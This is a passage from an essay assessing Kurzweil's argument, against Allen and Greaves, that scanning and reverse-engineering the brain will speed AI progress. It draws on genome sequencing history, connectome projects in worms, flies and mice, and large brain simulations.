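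The number of modules is much less certain. Kurzweil told Fortune that there are 300 million, down from the billion in his reply to Allen, and that each has about 100 neurons. A billion modules of that size would need 100 billion neurons, more than the entire brain has. Even 300 million would need 30 billion, and TheScienceBreaker's *The Lego bricks of the brain* gives the neocortex about ten billion. That article does report repeating "microcolumns" that may be the neocortex's basic processing units, but it describes the neocortex's architecture as still far from clear.

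Novella objected to the repetition argument because the modules "are not simply repeated". Each copy has its own connections to other regions and to the body, and those connections affect what it does. He thought Kurzweil had a point about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the visual field, but that this was the easiest case and a poor guide to the areas responsible for abstract thought. Myers also agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but insisted that each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake".

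Lichtman and his colleagues found large differences of this kind when they mapped all the nerve connections to a small muscle that moves a mouse's ear. They expected the left and right sides of the same animal to match. According to Harvard Gazette's *Neural wiring hints at nervous system gene limits* (2009), the two sides were not even close, and Lichtman compared the nervous system to football, where the rules stay the same but every game turns out differently. The Harvard MCB summary adds that the nerve fibres were much longer than they would be if the body kept wiring to a minimum.

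This result counts against both sides. Allen and Greaves were right that circuits are unique, even where Kurzweil would expect repetition. But evolution can't have refined each wiring pattern individually, because the two sides of a mouse have the same genes and their muscles do the same job. Much of the variation is probably accidental, and a modeller could ignore it. It is harder to say whether this is also true of the cortex, where some of the differences between circuits store what the animal has learned.

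Neuroscientists have found repetition on a smaller scale, in circuit motifs. *Sequential addition of neuronal stem cell temporal cohorts generates a feed-forward circuit* defines a motif as a pattern of connections between specific types of neuron that recurs across brain areas and species. In a feed-forward motif, for example, one neuron acts on a second both directly and through a third. Scheffer and colleagues found that pairs of neurons that connect to each other were unusually common in every region of the fly brain they mapped. They also found one group in which every cell connects to every other, which would have odds of about 1 in 10⁴³² if the wiring were random.

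Motifs provide some of the repetition Kurzweil's argument needs, but knowing them is far from understanding a brain, much as knowing the common types of logic gate is far from understanding a computer. The Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo reviewed them in *Architectures of Neuronal Circuits* (2021), and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reports his view that neuroscientists still have much to learn about how the motifs interact. Lichtman hopes that mapping the human brain will eventually become boring because researchers will have seen all its motifs. He and Luo therefore differ less than the kidney example suggests, since both expect patterns to recur and neither thinks that one module will explain the rest.

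### Ridley's verdict and the grid of fibres

Kurzweil repeated his answer to Allen in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), and the science writer Matt Ridley called it "persuasive" in a newspaper column. Ridley gave three reasons: the genome's 25 million bytes, the 300 million repeated circuits, and a then-recent discovery that much of the brain's wiring forms a grid, which he compared to the streets and elevators of Manhattan. The first reason is sound as a limit, although 25 million bytes is too low, and the second is partly right.

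Van Wedeen of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues published the grid finding in *Science* in March 2012, after Kurzweil's reply to Allen. They used a form of MRI that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and reported that the fibres run in parallel sheets that cross at right angles. Later that year, in the same journal, Marco Catani and colleagues measured the angles at which fibres cross throughout the brain, found that they did not support a grid, and concluded that the grid was most likely an artefact of the imaging method. Wedeen's group defended its finding. Ridley's column did not mention any doubt about it. Even if the grid is real, it is a pattern in the routes of large bundles of fibres, which are far coarser than the individual circuits that Allen and Greaves were writing about.

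## Does faster brain scanning lead to faster understanding?

Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how the brain works by studying brains, using scanners that improve as fast as computers do. Allen and Greaves had described this plan as scanning a brain's fine structure and simulating all of it from the bottom up. Kurzweil said they had misread him. In the passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reproduces, researchers work out how individual types of neuron behave, then gather information about how the brain's functional modules connect, and so learn the modules' methods. Engineers can then use those methods in AI.

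This requires less of neuroscience than simulating a brain would, because a single useful method would count as progress. But it does require understanding, which Allen and Greaves had said would come slowly, so Kurzweil had to show that it would come fast.

Kurzweil's example of a borrowed method comes from speech recognition, his own field. In *How to Create a Mind*, he says his work sped up greatly once his team had learned how the brain prepares and transforms sound. He gives no details there, but he probably meant the standard method borrowed from human hearing. People distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones, so engineers divide speech into bands that widen as frequency rises. OpenAI still prepared sound this way for Whisper, a speech recognizer it released in 2022, and left the network to learn the rest from recordings. A small piece of knowledge about the brain can evidently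 be useful for decades. But psychologists worked out the frequency scale behind these bands in the 1930s by asking people to compare tones, so it isn't evidence either way on whether better scanners produce such insights.

### The Human Genome Project as a precedent

Kurzweil expected fast progress mainly because of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. He says that halfway through the planned fifteen years, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, and critics were proposing basic limits on how fast it could be sequenced. The project was finished seven years later. If output doubles every year, 1% grows to 128% in seven years. A straight-line projection from the first half would have put the whole project at 750 years.

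The Human Genome Project's actual progress was less smooth. It began in October 1990, and its planned midpoint fell in the spring of 1998, when researchers had sequenced roughly 4% of the genome. They had passed 1% a year or two earlier. In April 2003 they declared the work complete, with about 92% of the genome sequenced. Going from roughly 4% to 92% in five years takes four and a half doublings, which is close to Kurzweil's rate of one a year.

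The project's leaders had planned to spend the early years on maps and cheaper methods, so the low figure in 1998 did not mean the project was failing. Then the biologist Craig Venter announced that his company would sequence the genome first, and the public project's funders responded by funding much more sequencing. Coverage rose from about 10% to more than 90%, in draft form, in roughly fifteen months. Competition and money contributed a good deal to the exponential growth at that point.

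Sequencing also had a known endpoint, because researchers knew roughly how many bases there were. Each base they read counted equally toward that total, whether they read it in 1992 or 2002. Novella had pointed out in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that sequencing was about equally hard throughout, whereas understanding the brain may not be. Nobody can say what 1% of an understanding of the brain would consist of, so nobody can count the doublings that remain. Even in the genome, the last 8% was harder. It was mostly repetitive DNA that the methods of 2003 could not put in order, and researchers did not complete it until 2022.

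### "Scientist's pessimism"

Kurzweil attributed experts' doubts about his predictions to what he called scientist's pessimism. Researchers struggle with the immediate problems of a technology's next generation, he wrote, so when someone describes the tenth generation "their eyes glaze over". A pioneer of integrated circuits had told him about the effort, more than thirty years earlier, to shrink chip features from 10 microns to 5. Most of the engineers thought features under 1 micron were too wild to contemplate, and raised objections about heat and fragility. By 2012 Intel was starting to use 22-nanometre features, about 450 times smaller than 10 microns.

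In *Planning A Head*, a response to *Scientific American*, Kurzweil gave a historical reason for the habit. A generation of technology used to last longer than a human generation, so looking one generation ahead was enough. He thought the public now needed informed opinion about the next 20 to 30 years.

Neuroscientists have also underestimated future progress. In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Researchers came close to this in 2025. But neuroscientists have been too optimistic too. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years, and nobody has built one. Kurzweil's diagnosis explains why an expert might be wrong about the distant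 future, but it can't be used to identify which experts are wrong. The question for the chip engineers was also how far they could reduce a length that they already knew how to measure and had been reducing for years.

### Exponential data, linear insight

The neuroscientist David Linden had argued against Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity is Far* in July 2011, three months before Allen and Greaves. He accepted that computers, microscopes, brain scanners and sequencing machines were improving exponentially, that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system, and that scientists would eventually understand it. But he objected that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight". Although the data grew exponentially, Linden thought understanding grew linearly.

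Linden's first example was the genome, from which he drew the opposite lesson to Kurzweil. Biologists learned from sequencing that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than expected but regulate them in more complex ways. But nobody could read the finished sequence and see how a fertilized egg becomes a baby. Linden thought the deeper advances had come slowly from small laboratories, such as the discovery that cells silence genes by attaching chemical tags to their DNA.

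Linden's other example was the Allen Brain Atlas, which Paul Allen's own institute had produced to map where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Linden called it a wonderful tool that had led to few "Eureka!" moments.

A letter in Commentary uses the reasoning he was attacking. A critic had written that advances in scanning had not yet greatly increased knowledge of the brain. The letter calls this "simply inconsistent" with the yearly doubling of information about the brain's structure and function. But both can be true, because a laboratory can double its images every year and still not know what the circuits in them do. The letter makes a better argument when it describes a computer model of more than a dozen regions of the auditory system, which performed very similarly to human listeners in hearing tests. The model is evidence that at least some early stages of hearing are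 understood.

Linden's own claim is incomplete, because "linear" needs a unit as much as "exponential" does, and he doesn't give one. Herper's 2012 Forbes article, *Inside Paul Allen's Quest To Reverse Engineer The Brain*, also reported a more productive use of the atlas. The neuroscientist Bradley Voytek wrote software that compared it with the words that appear together in scientific papers. He found, for instance, two brain areas where serotonin was expressed but that serotonin researchers were ignoring. The method produced 800 new ideas for scientists to test.

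Those 800 ideas also suggest why Linden could be right. Software can generate hypotheses as fast as the data arrive, but someone has to test each one, usually with live animals, and the number of laboratories that can do this does not double every year.

### The exchange after 2011

Neither Allen nor Greaves seems to have answered Kurzweil in print, and Greaves does not seem to have commented on the dispute again. Allen responded mainly by funding research. In March 2012 he gave his brain institute another $300 million for a ten-year plan to "drive toward a complete understanding of how the brain works" (Allen Institute, 2012).

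Allen did not expect to finish in ten years. Afflictor's *Understanding The Brain…Is Much Like A Being A Medieval Blacksmith* reproduces what he told Forbes that September. He compared neuroscientists to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet plane, who doesn't know what makes the engine go and has no theory of how air creates lift. He said that he and Bill Gates had learned to program within months because a computer is regular and simple, but that the brain was "hideously complex" and would take "decades and decades" more research.

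The comparison is apt because even a perfect drawing of the jet would not give a blacksmith the theory behind it. Yet Allen agreed with Kurzweil about the method, though not about how long it would take, and was funding something very like Kurzweil's programme. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Look at the Allen Institute for Brain Science*, his institute planned to study the mouse visual cortex to learn how nerve cells work in general, and to isolate all the kinds of cell in the brain. "In software," Allen said, "we call it reverse engineering."

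Research on cell types seems to partly support Allen's idea of a complexity brake. In 2012 scientists thought there might be about 1,000 types. In December 2023 researchers at Allen's institute published an atlas of the mouse brain, based on about four million cells, with 5,322 groups at its finest level. But the atlas also sorts the cells into 1,201 broader types and 34 classes, so the total depends on how finely one divides them. These levels also make the catalogue easier to work with than a list of 5,322 unrelated groups.

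Christof Koch, then the institute's chief scientific officer, reviewed *How to Create a Mind* in *Science* in February 2013. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes the review at length. Koch praised Kurzweil as an inventor but found his neuroscience inadequate, and said he had mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex. He agreed that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but wrote that "our understanding increases sublinearly", meaning that each year adds less than the year before. This claim is stronger than Linden's and nearly restates the complexity brake.

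Koch's evidence was that basic questions David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had asked about cortical circuits in 1962 were still unanswered, and that brain imaging had not changed standard medical practice. Both observations show that progress was slow, but showing that it was slowing down would require comparing one period with another. Koch worked for Allen, but he also ran one of the largest data-gathering efforts in neuroscience and had good reason to present its data as progress.

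Oren Etzioni, another of Allen's senior employees, ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he answered Kurzweil in person, on a panel after a talk by Kurzweil. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* quotes Etzioni's warning that people who extrapolate exponentials "can be exponentially wrong".

### How fast scanning has improved

Kurzweil said in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. In the notes to *How to Create a Mind*, the best resolution he lists for methods that leave an animal's brain intact is 500 microns in 1985, 50 in 1995, still 50 in 2004, and 0.07 in 2012. This is a 7,000-fold improvement in 27 years, or one doubling about every two years. Most of it came between 2004 and 2012, after nine years with no improvement.

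The sharpest scanning methods also have severe restrictions. Kurzweil wrote that noninvasive scanning had recently let researchers see individual connections between neurons forming and firing, but his own notes classify the optical methods that come closest to this as invasive. MRI, which works on a living person without surgery, had reached a resolution of about 100 microns, and a cube of brain tissue that wide contains dozens of neurons and well over a hundred thousand synapses. Electron microscopes had reached four nanometres, enough to trace every connection, but only in dead tissue cut into thin slices.

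Kurzweil hoped to escape this trade-off with nanobots, robots about seven microns across that would enter the brain through its capillaries by the late 2020s. No such device exists in 2026. Linden pointed out that brain cells have only tiny gaps between them, so a nanobot would be like a car trying to drive through a full car park with half an inch between the vehicles. The nanobot would also need a power source and a way to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies.

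### What the wiring diagrams explained

Slicing and imaging dead tissue has nevertheless gone well. It produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a brain. The table lists the largest results for three animals, along with a recent simulation.

| Project | Neurons | Synapses | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm connectome (1986) | 302 | about 7,000 | more than a decade's work |
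| Whole fruit fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | about 50 million | six years from published images to finished map, with about 33 person-years of checking |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (2025) | about 84,000 | 523 million | nine years, in a programme costing about $100 million |
| Simulated mouse cortex (2025) | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | run on a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion |

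From the worm to the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every four years. At that rate, the 19 more doublings needed for a human brain would take until about 2107. Progress has been much faster lately. Scheffer and colleagues published a partial map of the fly brain with 25,000 neurons in 2020, and the number then doubled about every 19 months until 2024. At that rate, a human map would arrive in the mid-2050s. Both dates are optimistic because human neurons are far larger than a fly's. But Kurzweil was right that this kind of data would grow exponentially.

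Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years, longer than for any other animal, and still can't predict all of its behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also signal to each other with chemicals that travel outside the synapses, which an anatomical map doesn't show.

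Researchers have learned more from the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of its whole brain from the connectome and from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for firing. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Roughly nine in ten of the model's predictions that they tested agreed with experiments. The model explains how a taste leads to a movement, but it can't explain why the same fly sometimes ignores the sugar, because it leaves out hunger, hormones and learning.

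Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system from the wiring of 64 cell types. The wiring map didn't include the properties of individual neurons, so they trained the model to detect motion in order to estimate the missing values. The model's activity then matched measurements from 26 earlier studies. This method worked only because biologists already knew that these circuits detect motion. For much of the human brain, nobody could specify the model's task so exactly.

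In the mouse project, researchers at the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, and then mapped the same tissue. They found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even across different visual areas, and that inhibitory cells connect more selectively than expected. These are general rules of the kind Kurzweil hoped for. But the map covers about a five-hundredth of one mouse brain, and by 2025 researchers had fully corrected the mapped wiring of only a small fraction of its neurons. The rules also describe which neurons connect without explaining how a mouse recognizes what it sees.

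### Simulating what nobody understands

If Cannon was right that a detailed scan could run without anyone understanding it, the difficulty would disappear. He thought this would be possible "sometime this century" unless experts had underestimated the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude. He hoped to record the brain's activity with functional MRI, which measures blood flow. By the figures in Kurzweil's notes, it can't separate events less than several hundred milliseconds apart, while a neuron fires in about one millisecond. The fly models support Cannon a little, since Shiu's team reproduced a behaviour without first having a theory of the circuit. The worm is harder for him to explain, because with only 302 neurons it should be the easiest case.

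Most large brain simulations do not use a scan of any particular brain. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes Markram as the creator of the world's most expensive brain simulation. In 2015 his group simulated about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses from a rat's cortex, using statistical rules to place the connections. The Human Brain Project, which he helped found, spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023 and produced a detailed atlas and shared software, but no simulation of a human brain.

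In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions reported the mouse simulation in the table, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It covers the entire cortex, with 86 connected regions, and takes about 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity. The team assembled it from databases of cell types and connections. It doesn't learn, because the strengths of its synapses stay fixed, and it has no body or normal sensory input. Researchers can use it to study how waves of activity or seizures might spread. On this evidence, Allen and Greaves were right to expect that computers would become powerful enough for this sort of work and to doubt that anyone would know what to put in them.

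Some neuroscientists would accept a different kind of understanding. Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and his co-authors propose that AI could help create "a new, functionally grounded definition" of understanding, along with models that predict what circuits do. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects future neuroscientists to have vastly more collective knowledge, but doubts that any one of them will feel they understand the brain, even in 2118. If prediction is enough, Kurzweil's case is stronger, because predictive models get better with more data. But he proposed that engineers extract methods from the brain, and they can't do that with a model that predicts what neurons do without revealing how they do it.

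In *How the Brain Is Computing the Mind*, the neuroscientist Ed Boyden (2016) says that tools come first, then data, then theory, and finally understanding. By that account, Kurzweil was right to begin with scanners, but work on theory had hardly started, as his critics pointed out.

The mouse project also came close to directly testing Kurzweil's proposal. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for it in order to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and improve machine learning. The project has not yet produced a method that AI developers widely use. So far, AI has helped the brain mapping more than the mapping has helped AI, because the researchers relied on neural networks to trace the wiring through the images and could not have mapped half a billion synapses by hand.
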